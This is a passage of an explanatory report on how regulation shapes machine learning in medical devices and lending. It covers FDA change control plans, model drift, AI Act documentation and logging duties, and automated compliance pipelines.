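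An old cohort also can't show how the software performs on today's patients. The scans date from 2005 to 2018 and come from two US centres. This test would miss any drop in version 1's accuracy caused by newer scanners, and it could miss a fault in version 2 that appears only on newer scans. One solution would be to keep the old cohort for the paired comparison and add a new group of recent patients for each update.

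Outside researchers would find it hard to check the work because the full design and training procedure are proprietary and the registries and hospitals control access to the scans they supplied.

### Why few devices have a plan

In *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (2026), Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues looked for change plans among AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. They found plans for 43 of 794 devices, or 5.4%, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

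Other counts are higher, but by any count most new AI devices have no plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices from 2024 alone, or 16.7%. A review of radiology products, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* (2026), counted 22 AI devices with plans cleared in 2025. These two partial counts total 50, more than the 43 that Dabek and colleagues found over three years. The counts may differ because the records are inconsistent. The radiology review found that the FDA's database conflicted with its summaries of individual devices for 9 of 34 products.

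One explanation for the low uptake is that plans for pre-approved changes are new. The FDA authorised the first plan for an AI device in the third quarter of 2023 and did not finish its guidance until December 2024. Of the 34 radiology AI devices with plans by April 2026, about two-thirds got clearance in 2025. Innolitics counted plans in 12 of the 86 authorisations from the second quarter of 2026, or 14%. Uptake seems to be rising, but the counts were made differently, so the trend is uncertain.

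The limits on what a plan may cover are probably another reason. A company has to predict its updates before its first product is on sale, when it knows least about how hospitals will use it. IMVARIA had to foresee the new branch of Fibresolve before the FDA authorised version 1. Freyer and colleagues note that, in US makers' experience, a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept. If the FDA and a company can't agree on a plan, the company can withdraw it and the agency may still authorise the device. A company in a hurry to start selling may do so.

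For some makers, a plan may not be worth the work. Lunit, which makes software for reading mammograms, changed its model and outputs through a Special 510(k) in the spring of 2026. A company that expects one such update a year might rather wait about a month for a decision than write and defend a plan in advance. Of the 12 authorisations with plans that quarter, 11 went through the slower ordinary route. A plan therefore doesn't guarantee a quick review, though the products differ too much to tell whether the plans caused the delay.

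Dabek and colleagues concluded that the barriers have not been identified. They found that companies with different levels of experience had obtained plans, which is evidence against the idea that only experts can manage the process. A survey asking makers what they wanted to change, and what the FDA refused, would help distinguish between the explanations.

The low uptake also suggests that the change rules may not be the main reason models stay frozen. If they were, and the plans offered a real way around them, more companies would probably have adopted one. Either the plans are too narrow or many makers have other reasons not to update their models, such as the cost of new data. The European banks described earlier also don't let their models learn after deployment, even though device law does not apply to them.

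### Europe's proposal and its critics

The AI Act already allows changes that a provider has described in advance, but Afdideh and colleagues find no EU equivalent of the American change plan. EU device law has no such provision, so a planned update could be exempt from reassessment under the AI Act and still need it under device law. The European Commission's December 2025 proposal would close this gap by adding change plans to device law.

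Freyer and colleagues welcome the proposal but think it solves only part of the problem. Makers of innovative products often can't predict the changes they will need. A plan also can't accommodate a diagnostic model that learns continuously from new patients, or an AI agent that consults a medical database that others keep updating. Freyer and colleagues want the Commission to specify what evidence and monitoring an unplanned change requires and when such a change should lead to a new assessment.

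Some critics think the American system is already too permissive. *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) argues that the FDA has treated the difficulty of evaluating AI as a reason to move from preventing harm to correcting it afterwards. That approach depends on good monitoring and quick action once a product is on sale, and Kim thinks the agency has a poor record on both. Kim accepts that the approach might work with enough money and political will, but would rather see medical AI regulated as a drug or overseen by a new centre within the FDA.

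This criticism doesn't fully apply to change plans, because the FDA reviews the tests and the required results before any update goes out. But the maker then runs the tests and decides whether the update has passed, and much of the disagreement is about whether that is acceptable. It seems reasonable for a small change with a precise pass mark, such as support for one more scanner. It is harder to defend when the maker also chooses which patients to test and can try several versions before reporting a result.

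### Whether freezing protects patients

A locked model's accuracy can still change if a hospital buys new scanners, starts treating older patients, or has doctors who change how they order tests. This problem is called drift, and a locked model can't adapt to it. But retraining can also go wrong, and locking the model protects patients from a bad update.

Afdideh and colleagues illustrate both risks with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from intensive-care records. They retrained it repeatedly and tested each version on the same 4,067 patients. When they doubled the training set from 8,134 to 16,268 records from one hospital, sensitivity rose from 0.723 to 0.753 and specificity fell from 0.933 to 0.929. The AUC rose only from 0.922 to 0.924, so the model had hardly improved at ranking patients by risk, and a hospital that kept the first version would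 have lost little. When the researchers later added 25,000 deliberately corrupted records, sensitivity fell to 0.428. The fixed test set revealed the drop, and the system rejected the new version.

They also tested whether software could detect a change in patients, using a score based on 34 measurements. With batches of 25 patients, the score distinguished a second hospital from the first with an AUC of 0.82. With 100 or more, it did so perfectly. At the chosen threshold, it raised no false alarms and caught every batch from the second hospital once batches reached 500 patients. The score shows only that the patients differ, and confirmed diagnoses are needed to tell whether the model has become less accurate for them.

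Gradual drift can go unnoticed. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 adverse events involving AI devices in the FDA's database. Hospitals and manufacturers report individual incidents to that database, such as a missed bleed that harmed a patient. Nobody has to report a slow fall in accuracy from 92% to 87%, because it isn't a single incident. The lack of reports about declining accuracy is therefore poor evidence that frozen models stay accurate.

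Recalls provide better evidence about sudden faults. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises a study, led by Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University, of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of these devices had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had not been through clinical trials.

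Early recalls suggest that many of these faults were present when the product went on sale. Freezing a faulty model preserves the fault until the maker fixes it, and better testing before sale would do more good than a rule about later changes. But the study followed devices authorised after 2022 for only a short time, so it could only have recorded early recalls for them, and the 43% figure probably exaggerates how early faults appear. The study also left out software updates that makers did not label as recalls. Since nearly all marketed models are locked, it can't show whether models that change would have had more or fewer recalls.

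A change plan could give patients some of the benefits of both approaches if it specified when the maker should act as well as what it may change. In the radiology review, none of the public summaries for the 34 AI devices with plans described continuous performance monitoring or a level of drift that would lead to retraining. The summaries scored an average of 5 out of 8 for completeness, though the confidential plans may contain more. A plan permits updates but doesn't require them, so a device with a plan can stay frozen while its accuracy falls.

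## How documentation duties push teams towards automated pipelines

Documentation duties are likely to push teams towards automated pipelines most when they release often, because a pipeline lets them do much of the clerical work once instead of repeating it at every release. Several published projects have automated part of a compliance file, though many of the teams seem to have started out wanting faster releases and fitted the rules in later.

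### What goes into the file

Under the AI Act, authorities and notified bodies must be able to judge from the technical file whether a system complies. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 11* page lets medical device makers keep a single file for both the Act and device law.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents of the documentation in nine points. The longest, on development, requires the provider to describe where the data came from, how staff labelled and cleaned them, what the system optimises for, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the computing power used, and any pre-trained models from other companies. Other points cover accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes, risk management, changes over the system's lifetime and monitoring after sale. The provider also has to explain why its performance metrics,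 such as AUC, suit the system.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the annex into a checklist for providers of recruitment software. The European Commission can amend the annex, so the checklist also covers which parts of the file an amendment would affect.

A medical device maker already keeps much of this material. ISO 13485 sets the international standard for device makers' quality management, and IEC 62304 covers the development and maintenance of device software. *Continuous design control for machine learning in certified medical systems* (Stirbu, Granlund and Mikkonen, 2022) describes how a maker turns users' needs into system requirements, then software requirements, then small units of code, with reviews and tests along the way. For the head-scan software, the need might be that radiologists see urgent scans first, and one requirement might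 be a result within two minutes. An examiner should be able to trace that requirement to the code that meets it and the test that verifies it.

In the United States, ISO 13485 became part of the FDA's quality rule on 2 February 2026. According to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* page, inspectors can now read internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which the old rule exempted. The agency expects no extra burden because device makers already give these records to other regulators. Staff may still write less frankly in internal audits that inspectors can read.

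Documentation guidance for US banks has become less detailed. SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), has one short paragraph on documentation, which mentions continuity of operations and tracking recommendations, responses and exceptions. The OCC withdrew its handbook booklet on model risk the same day SR 26-2 was issued. Banks still need a development file, however, because validators have to judge the developer's evidence.

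| Item | AI Act, Annex IV | Device software file | US bank model file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intended purpose and version | Medical purpose and users' needs | Purpose and business use |
| Design | Logic, key choices, reasons and trade-offs | Requirements traced to units of code | Method, assumptions and judgments |
| Data | Origin, selection, labelling and cleaning | Mostly general duties on safety and performance | Selection, quality and relevance |
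| Outside components | Pre-trained models and tools, and how the provider used or changed them | Each component's version and risks | Vendor's design, data and performance |
| Testing | Metrics, possible discrimination, logs and signed reports | Tests of units, their integration and the whole system, plus clinical evidence | Tests on other samples and later periods |
| Risk | Harm to health, safety and fundamental rights | Harm to patients | Mainly financial harm to the bank |
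| Legal force | High-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Binding now | Not binding |

A device maker adapting its documentation to Annex IV would probably need to add the most detail about training data, while a bank would probably need to add the most about harm to applicants. Some entries also need more than one justification. Khan and Saeed point out that a maker can obtain and process health data lawfully and still break the AI Act if the data don't represent the patients the system is for.

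### One retraining by hand and through a pipeline

Suppose a lender retrains its boosted-tree credit model on three more months of loans. An analyst exports the loans to a file, runs the training program on a laptop, tries several settings and keeps the best model. The analyst copies the number of loans, the settings and the AUC into a document, emails it to the validators and saves their reply as proof of approval. A year later, an examiner asks which loans the model was trained on. If someone has since corrected the exported file and saved it under the same name, the lender can no longer rebuild the model.

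With a pipeline, the analyst proposes the change in a version control system, which stores every version of the code under its own identifier. The pipeline computes a hash of the data, a short string that changes if even one loan changes. It checks the data for impossible values, trains the model with the stored settings and random seed, runs the tests and fills in a documentation template. It then blocks the release until a named validator approves that exact version.

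| Entry | What the pipeline can fill in | What a person has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Data version | Hash, source, dates and number of loans | Whether these loans suit the purpose |
| Code version | Identifier and versions of outside software | Why any new component is acceptable |
| Parameters | Settings and random seed | Why the team chose them |
| Test results | AUC, calibration and results by group | Whether these are the right measures, and a signature |
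| Approval | Name, time and model version | The decision |
| Purpose and design reasons | Last release's text | Any change in use or reasoning |
| Foreseeable misuse | Last release's text | New ways in which staff or applicants might misuse the system |

The entries in the last two rows can go out of date. This can happen in handwritten files too, but automation makes it worse. If the lender starts offering loans to students, the pipeline will reprint the old statement of purpose under a new date, and the file will look current. The lender can make someone confirm these entries before each release, but a busy developer may confirm them without reading them.

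Some entries require information that neither the pipeline nor the staff can get. SR 26-2 acknowledges that banks may not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology. Khan and Saeed warn that a company building a medical product on someone else's general-purpose model may have no contractual way to get the documents it needs, and they advise making those documents a condition of purchase.

### How many releases make a pipeline worthwhile

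The saving depends on how often the team releases. Suppose that documenting one release by hand takes 40 hours, of which 30 go on entries a machine could fill in and 10 on entries that need judgment. A pipeline cuts the 30 hours to 6, because someone still has to check the output, and leaves the 10 hours unchanged. It takes 240 hours to build and 40 hours a year to maintain, or 360 hours over three years. Over n releases, the team saves

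24n − 360 hours

These figures are invented, but any team could put in its own.

| Releases a year | Hours over three years, by hand | Hours over three years, with a pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 408 |
| 5 | 600 | 600 |
| 12 | 1,440 | 936 |

A team with no documentation duty would still keep some records. If those took 12 hours per release by hand and 4 with a pipeline, the team would need 45 releases in three years, or 15 a year, to recover the time spent building it. In this example, the duty changes the decision only for teams that release between 5 and 15 times a year. A team that releases every week would build the pipeline even without the duty, and a team that releases once a year would spend less time keeping records by hand.

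Many device makers are probably near or below the bottom of that range. AI devices on the 510(k) route waited a median of 151 days for a decision in 2024, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, so a maker that needs a new decision for every update might manage two releases a year. By limiting releases, change control weakens the case for automation that the documentation duty creates. A change plan could restore some of that case by allowing more frequent releases, and a company with several products could use one pipeline for all of them.

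The calculation leaves out the cost of mistakes. A lender that can't rebuild a model for an examiner may lose much more than the cost of a few hundred hours of staff time, so a pipeline could be worthwhile even with one release a year.

### Oravizio and other regulated pipelines

Oravizio is medical software that estimates a patient's risk of infection, repeat surgery or death after a hip or knee replacement. The Finnish software company Solita developed it with a hospital that had more than ten years of surgical records. Granlund, Stirbu and Mikkonen (2021), in *Towards Regulatory-Compliant MLOps*, reviewed how the two organisations built version 1.0. (MLOps is the practice of automating and monitoring machine learning from development through to use, and Granlund worked at Solita.)

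The ordinary software went through an established process with automated tests and formal release reviews, but the machine learning work was largely manual. Staff combined the data, chose the inputs, and trained and validated the models at least partly by hand. They ran scripts on their own computers and passed the finished models to the software developers through a network drive. Oravizio still obtained the CE mark needed to sell a device in the EU, so the device rules of the time evidently did not require an automated pipeline.

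Granlund and colleagues give two main reasons for the manual work. The project began as research, with no decision at the start to sell a product. The hospital also had to follow rules protecting patient records, which worked against automation because only a few accredited data scientists could enter the system that held the records, while the other developers worked at Solita. *MLOps Challenges in Multi-Organization Setup* (2021) uses this split as an example of how hard it is to integrate a machine learning pipeline across two organisations.

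The EU's upcoming Medical Device Regulation prompted the review. By then the team had another reason to automate, because retraining on 45,000 patient records instead of about 30,000 had improved the models somewhat. Granlund and colleagues proposed a pipeline inside the hospital's system that would check new data against set limits, retrain the models, compare them with the accepted versions and write a validation report. Only the models and the report would leave the hospital. The pipeline was a design for later versions, and they did not report any hours saved or errors avoided.

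In their 2022 follow-up, Stirbu and colleagues proposed using pull requests as the formal design reviews that device rules require. A pull request is a developer's proposal to change the code, which a colleague reviews before it is added to the main version. Programmers already work this way, so the review record would come from their normal work. But Stirbu and colleagues observe that many data scientists don't know the version control tools programmers use. A documentation duty could therefore change these data scientists' working habits more than it would change software developers'.

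Much of the other work on regulated pipelines also starts from methods that programmers already liked. *DevOps in an ISO 13485 Regulated Environment* (2020) reviews attempts by device companies to adopt DevOps, a set of practices for releasing software quickly and often. The benefits it describes are shorter time to market, better quality and safer products, which a company would want even without audits. Toivakka (2021), in *Integration of EU medical device regulatory requirements into a CI/CD pipeline*, likewise fits the device rules into software that automatically tests and delivers each change. Granlund, Stirbu and Mikkonen (2024), in *Towards regulatory compliant lifecycle for AI-based medical devices in EU*, add regulatory tasks to an existing model of AI development. The rules shaped the pipelines in these projects but don't seem to be the reason people wanted them.

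US banks may provide better evidence. If documentation duties were the main reason for their automated pipelines, banks should invest less in them now that the guidance is lighter. If investment does not fall, speed and reliability were probably reason enough. There appears to be no public data on this yet.

### Automatically generated compliance files

*MLOps-Driven Automation of Regulatory Documentation for AI-Based Medical Software* (Rosmarino, Mallardi et al., November 2025) describes a tool that writes two of the documents in a device file. One lists the product's own software, and the other lists "software of unknown provenance", which includes the free packages that most machine learning projects depend on. The maker has to identify each package, track its version and assess its risks.

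The tool runs whenever a developer opens a pull request. It reads the project's files and change history, looks up each package in a public index, fills in the two lists and saves them with the code. Rosmarino and colleagues tried it on a public project that detects COVID-19 on CT scans. The tool recorded names, versions, licences and maintainers for more than 30 packages, but left a person to fill in the risk classes and the reasons for using each package.

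The evaluation compared the tool's output with information in the project's own repository, which was also the tool's main source. Agreement shows that the tool copied the information correctly, but a package that the developers had forgotten to declare could be missing from both. The evaluation did not measure the time saved, and no regulator reviewed the lists.

*TechOps* (2025) covers more of the technical documentation the AI Act requires, with open-source templates for documenting data, models and applications at each stage of development. The feedback collected from industry can show whether the templates seem useful, but not whether documentation made with them would pass an assessment.

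In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) measured how long an audit takes with and without automatic checks. They wrote 43 checks based on the AI Act and applied them to two systems that companies were already using. One was a high-risk advice chatbot that searches 84,000 documents before a language model writes an answer. A team of lawyers and engineers took 72 hours to audit the chatbot by hand and found eight problems. With the automatic checks, the audit took 18 hours and found the same eight.

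People spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing the failures the checks had flagged, so only about 4 hours went on collecting evidence. The 18 hours do not seem to include writing the checks or connecting them to the chatbot. Paul and Nandy designed the checks and judged the results themselves, tested only two systems, and don't report how many false alarms the checks raised. The 75% saving is therefore probably close to the best case for a repeat audit.

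Turning a legal duty into a check also requires choices that the law leaves open. For robustness, Paul and Nandy set the pass mark at

max(floor, documented level − allowed drop)

If a provider's technical file states that the system resists 95% of test attacks, and the provider allows a drop of 3 points, the system must resist at least 92%. If the file stated 90% instead, the system would need to resist only 87%, which is still above a floor of 85%. The formula therefore gives a provider a reason to understate performance in the file, although an assessor can challenge the figures.

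Another check flagged the company for having people review only 50 of the chatbot's 12,000 daily answers, which the software calculated was far too few to detect a 5% fall in quality with 95% confidence. An automatic check like this can give a precise verdict from a debatable formula, because the number of answers needed depends on what "detect" means. If 5% of answers are bad, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one, so 50 is only slightly short. Estimating the share of bad answers to within 5 percentage points takes about 385.

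Regulation motivated this project, which Paul and Nandy designed around the AI Act's original deadline of August 2026. But they are researchers offering a method, so their work doesn't show that companies are building such pipelines in response to the Act.

### Files drafted by language models

Language models can write the parts of the file that a conventional pipeline leaves blank, such as the intended purpose and the reasons for a design. At least one seller already advertises a tool for this, on a page titled *Article 11*. The tool uses Anthropic's Claude Opus to draft the technical documentation, the instructions for use and the declaration of conformity (the provider's formal statement that the system meets the law) from structured details about a system. Each generated section carries a label about review. The advertisement shows that such tools are on sale, but not that their files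 are accurate.

*AIReg-Bench* (2025) uses a language model to write extracts of technical documentation, which then serve as test material for models that assess compliance. The writing model receives part of the AI Act, a short description of a system and a profile of how well the system should comply. The prompt requires consistent and plausible numbers, but they need not come from real tests. The danger is that the same method could produce convincing documentation for a system that nobody has tested.

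A reviewer can't rely much on a file being fluent and complete, and has to trace a reported AUC to a test log and the log to a particular model and data set. An ordinary pipeline makes this possible because it takes the figure directly from the test. A language model with access to the code and logs could also link each sentence it drafts to its evidence, but there appears to be no published study of how many errors such drafts contain or how many a human reviewer catches.

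*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) reports on a contest in which AI assistants answered questions about the AI Act, such as whether the technical documentation must specify the required hardware. Writing accurate documentation is harder than answering such questions from the law, because it requires facts that are scattered across a company.

### Whether documents match systems

Documentation can become inaccurate within weeks. The company behind Paul and Nandy's chatbot kept a FactSheet, IBM's format for describing an AI system. In six weeks, the company rebuilt the chatbot's document collection three times, and the rate of made-up answers to a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%, but nobody updated the FactSheet. The language model had not changed, so a rule requiring new documentation only after retraining would not have required an update.

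None of the 12 problems in the two systems had been flagged in the existing documentation. The second system, which writes marketing text, had a model card, a short standard description of a model's intended use and test results. As Paul and Nandy acknowledge, people write these documents to inform readers, not to check a running system. Two systems are also too few to show how often model cards are out of date.

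Stirbu and colleagues propose having software generate the model card and add information on risk management and data. This should keep version numbers and test results current, but the card will repeat the old result if nobody tests the system again.

For medical devices, the public sees only a summary of the maker's file. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the summaries for all 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024.

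| Information in the public summary | Share of 168 devices |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 54.2% |
| Sex of patients in the data | 43.5% |
| Both sensitivity and specificity | 29.2% |
| Race or ethnicity of patients in the data | 15.5% |

The figure for sensitivity and specificity probably exaggerates the gap, since neither measure suits software that sharpens an image or outlines an organ. Patients' race or ethnicity is relevant to more kinds of device, and without it a hospital can't easily tell whether the test patients resembled its own. Reporting of race or ethnicity has improved since the period from 1995 to 2023, when it was given for 3.6% of authorised devices. The summaries alone can't show whether the FDA's reviewers received the missing information.

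The same study cites a review that found nearly a fifth of AI devices on the US market were advertised with capabilities beyond their authorised uses. In those cases, the technical file may describe the reviewed product correctly, and better documentation would not correct the advertising.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, includes an example model card and a sample public summary with a model card in it. A standard format would make omissions easier to spot, though the guidance is non-binding.

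### Better design or more paperwork

Documentation can improve a system if the team writes it early enough to act on what it learns. A team that has to state where its data came from may discover that nobody knows. Paul and Nandy found that a third of the 42,000 examples the company had used to fine-tune the chatbot's language model had no recorded source. Those examples came from a contractor with no documented quality process, and the company could still check or replace them.

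Oravizio offers some evidence that the prospect of review can affect design. Its developers started with more than 750 possible inputs and aimed for a small set whose effects surgeons could understand. They also locked the models and chose ones that always give the same output for the same input, to make validation easier. Granlund and colleagues describe these last two choices as part of the regulatory strategy. But the team selected XGBoost over logistic regression because it performed best, so planning for review did not push them to the simplest model. They might also have wanted a short list of inputs anyway, because it saves surgeons time.

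The argument that documentation becomes mere paperwork is strongest when a team writes it after making the important decisions. The team can then choose reasons that sound good, and reviewers may never learn what it actually considered. Automation makes this easier. A company could generate a complete Annex IV file the day before release without changing anything in the product, and a reviewer who checks only that every section has text would accept it.

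A company could test whether documentation improves design by randomly choosing which of several similar projects to document during development and which to document just before release. Independent reviewers could then count the faults in the finished systems without knowing which group each came from. None of the pipeline studies described here did this. They measured hours, completed fields or agreement with an audit, and a team can do well on all of those with a badly designed model.

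## Logging requirements and what systems record

A team can write most of a technical file after it finishes the product, but it can't reconstruct a log of decisions the system has already made but didn't record. Someone therefore has to decide what to log before the system goes into use. This means logging requirements affect a system's design more directly than documentation requirements do.

### Articles 12, 19 and 26 of the AI Act

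Article 12 of the AI Act sets out the duty to record events automatically. The logs are meant to help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after sale, and help the organisations that use the system check its operation (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must include the database searched and the people who verified a match.

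The company BAUER GROUP overlooks this limit in its notes on the Act and applies the biometric list to high-risk systems in general. A lender that logged only the items on that list would leave out the model version and the score.

Whoever controls the logs must keep them. Article 19 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) (European Commission, *Article 26*) gives deployers the same duty. If a lender runs a vendor's scoring model on its own servers, most of the duty probably falls on the lender. Banks keep these logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

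Six months is a short time to keep logs of credit decisions. If an applicant is refused in January and complains in September, the lender may already have deleted the log entry, although a regulator could argue that the system's purpose required keeping it longer. Smaller companies may also struggle to show what they keep. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes mid-sized companies that have retention policies but can't prove that the policies cover their AI systems.

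Two draft technical standards should supply the missing detail. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* is a European standard written for Article 12. It builds on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which appears in CEN's *Artificial intelligence*. In June, Smith reported in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. In July, Luxembourg's standards body still listed both as under development (Portail Qualité, *AI Act and Standardization*, 2026).

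CEN plans to publish the European standard on 30 May 2027, about six months before the duties for credit scoring begin. A provider designing a log in December 2026 therefore has to work from drafts that may change. Even after publication, following the standard won't create a legal presumption of compliance until the Commission has reviewed it and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The process has also drawn complaints about openness, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) calls on the Commission to make it more transparent.

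Under the European draft, the provider sets the level of traceability that suits the system's purpose. Article 12 traceability is defined as the ability to reconstruct "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning" from the logs. The account must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This standard does not require the ability to repeat each decision exactly. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the logs must be kept until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause, which could take much longer than six months.

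### Training runs, decisions and human interventions

A lender records three kinds of event. A training record identifies the data, code, settings and random seed that produced a model. A decision record shows what that model did with one application, and an intervention record shows what a staff member did about the result.

It is unclear how much of the training process Article 12 covers. AAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, connects the article to experiment tracking, data versioning and a unique identifier for each training run. But the European Commission's *Recital 71* page lists training and testing processes under technical documentation and mentions automatic logs separately. The international draft lists model development as an occasion for logging. A provider whose pipeline already saves these details for its technical documentation can satisfy either reading.

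Human interventions need their own log entries because the final decision may not show that they occurred. If a loan officer approves an applicant whom the model would have refused, a log with only the approval makes the model's approval rate look higher than it was. Times matter too, because an officer who confirms 400 refusals in a day, each within five seconds of opening the file, is probably not reviewing them. A companion European draft covers human oversight. Its German comment period, announced in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), ended on 7 October 2026.

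### A log entry for one refused loan

The international draft suggests that a log entry may contain a timestamp, a source, an event code, a severity level and the data itself. A lender using boosted trees might expand these fields as follows (the values are invented):

| Field | Example | Role in a replay one year later |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 7F3A-0192 | Locates the entry |
| Time | 3 December 2026, 14:07:22 UTC | Needed if the code calculates an input from the date, such as the age of an account |
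| Source and event code | Loan server 4, credit decision | Not needed |
| Model version | Hash of the model file | Needed |
| Software versions | Scoring code 5.3 and its packages | Needed |
| Inputs as the model received them | Income €31,200, debt ratio 0.46 and 28 others, with gaps marked | Needed |
| Origin of the inputs | Credit bureau report 88120, received 14:07:19 | Needed only to check the inputs |
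| Random seed | None | Needed if scoring involves chance |
| Model output | 11.8% chance of default | Needed for comparison |
| Decision rules | Rule set 12, refuse above 8% | Needed |
| Reasons given | Debt ratio, missed payments, with the explanation method and its settings | Needed to reproduce the reasons |
| Staff action | Officer 218 opened the file at 14:20 and confirmed the refusal at 14:31 | Nobody can replay it, so the record is the only evidence |

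To replay the decision, an examiner loads the model file whose hash matches the entry, runs it with the same software on the stored inputs, and checks that it returns 11.8%. The examiner then applies rule set 12. The entry only points to the model, the code and the rules, so the lender has to keep those for as long as it keeps the log. Deleting one old model file could make 80,000 entries impossible to replay.

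A matching result shows that the lender has identified the right model and inputs. The examiner still needs the applicant's credit report or payslip to verify the income of €31,200.

The lender's log needs little storage. If the lender receives a million applications a year and each entry takes 4 kilobytes, the log grows by 4 gigabytes a year. Keeping a 50-kilobyte credit report with every entry raises that to 54 gigabytes a year, or 378 gigabytes over seven years, which fits on a laptop. Medical images take much more space. A head scan with 200 slices of 512 by 512 pixels, at two bytes a pixel, takes about 105 megabytes, so a million scans would take 105 terabytes. But the hospital already archives its scans, so the log needs only a reference to each file and a hash to show that the file hasn't changed.

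The larger difficulties are probably in engineering. According to the international draft, logging adds complexity and can slow a system down. The draft also calls for the provider to specify what happens when the log's memory fills up. A lender could either stop making decisions until it fixes the log or continue without a record.

### What breaks a replay

The most common problem is that data sources change. Suppose the lender saves only the applicant's identifier and requests the credit bureau's report again a year later. The bureau may have corrected an error, removed an old debt or changed its definition of a missed payment. The model then receives different inputs and may approve the applicant it had refused. Saving the inputs as the model received them avoids this.

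The random seed matters when a lender retrains a credit model, but trained boosted trees give the same score for the same inputs, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. Those differences matter only for an applicant almost exactly at the cut-off. The stated reasons for a decision are less stable because some versions of SHAP estimate each input's contribution from a random sample, so a second run could swap two reasons of nearly equal weight.

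A language model usually chooses each word at random from a set of likely ones, so the same question can produce different answers. Saving the random seed helps reproduce an answer only if the company also controls the model and the machines it runs on.

Even a careful log can be insufficient when a system relies on an outside supplier's model. For example, a lender might send bank statements to a supplier's model to classify an applicant's spending, and the supplier may replace that model without notice. The lender can save the classification and replay its own part of the decision, but it can't find out why the supplier's model labelled a rent payment as gambling. To investigate that, it would need a contract requiring the supplier to name the model version in every response and keep old versions available.

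Under the European draft's definition, a lender might comply without being able to replay decisions, as long as the log shows that the approved version ran within its intended purpose, though this is an inference from the draft. A lender may still want replay to defend itself, since an applicant who alleges discrimination will ask about one decision rather than the system in general.

### What developers record today

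*Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 public GitHub projects that used libraries for fairness, explanation, privacy or security. Their developers had probably thought about these subjects more than most developers. The researchers found 2,937 relevant logging statements, the lines of code that write to a log, and classified a random sample of 340 by hand.

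| What the statement records | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No metric, such as a debugging message | 249 | 73.2% |
| Training settings | 48 | 14.1% |
| Model performance | 17 | 5.0% |
| Model weights | 15 | 4.4% |
| Unclear | 11 | 3.2% |

An auditor could use the settings and performance figures to check how a team trained its model. But the researchers found no logs of fairness measures, each input's contribution to a prediction, or the settings that determine how well a model protects the privacy of people in its training data. Developers often calculated these figures without logging them. One credit-risk project saved its fairness results in a separate spreadsheet, which an auditor could read if they knew about it, but such a file is weak evidence unless it is linked to a model version and a date.

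The study doesn't show how many projects recorded individual decisions. The researchers were looking for metrics, so they might have put a line that saved an applicant's inputs and score in the "no metric" group. A company may also store its decisions in a database without using a logging library. These were open-source projects, many of them probably never used on real customers, and none appears to have had a legal duty to keep logs. The results describe what developers do by default, a useful baseline for measuring the effect of such a duty.

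Foalem and colleagues also emailed 2,735 contributors and got 22 replies, mostly from researchers. Twenty-one respondents agreed that logging fairness measures is vital for audits, though the wording of the question ("Do you agree that...") encouraged agreement. When asked what they actually considered, documented or logged, 20 chose performance measures such as accuracy, and nobody chose measures of whether a model treats similar individuals alike. One respondent blamed a lack of "top-down commitment", which a legal duty might create.

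*Empirical Characterization of Logging Smells in Machine Learning Code* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2026), by the same group, sets out a plan to look for recurring bad practices in the logging code of 444 active projects, which contain 86,143 logging statements. Its main hypothesis is that using a general logging tool alongside one made for machine learning may lead to duplicated, inconsistent or scattered records. For example, the general log might show that training finished at 14:00 while the other holds the accuracy, with nothing to connect the two.

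The plan contains no results yet. Its more basic hypothesis, that machine learning code contains recurring logging defects, is almost certainly true, so the frequency of each defect will be more informative. The researchers will use a language model, GPT-4o mini, to suggest defects and check its suggestions by hand. In an experiment they cite, the same model added logging statements to machine learning programs. It put many of them where human developers had, but added far too many others. Newer models may do better, but if they don't, automatically written code could produce larger logs that are harder to search.

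### The conflict with data protection

A log that supports replay holds the income, debts and missed payments of everyone who applied, including people the lender refused and whose data it has no other reason to keep. EU data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. Articles 19 and 26(6) let that law override the six-month minimum, but they don't specify how long a lender may keep an entry in case someone asks for a replay.

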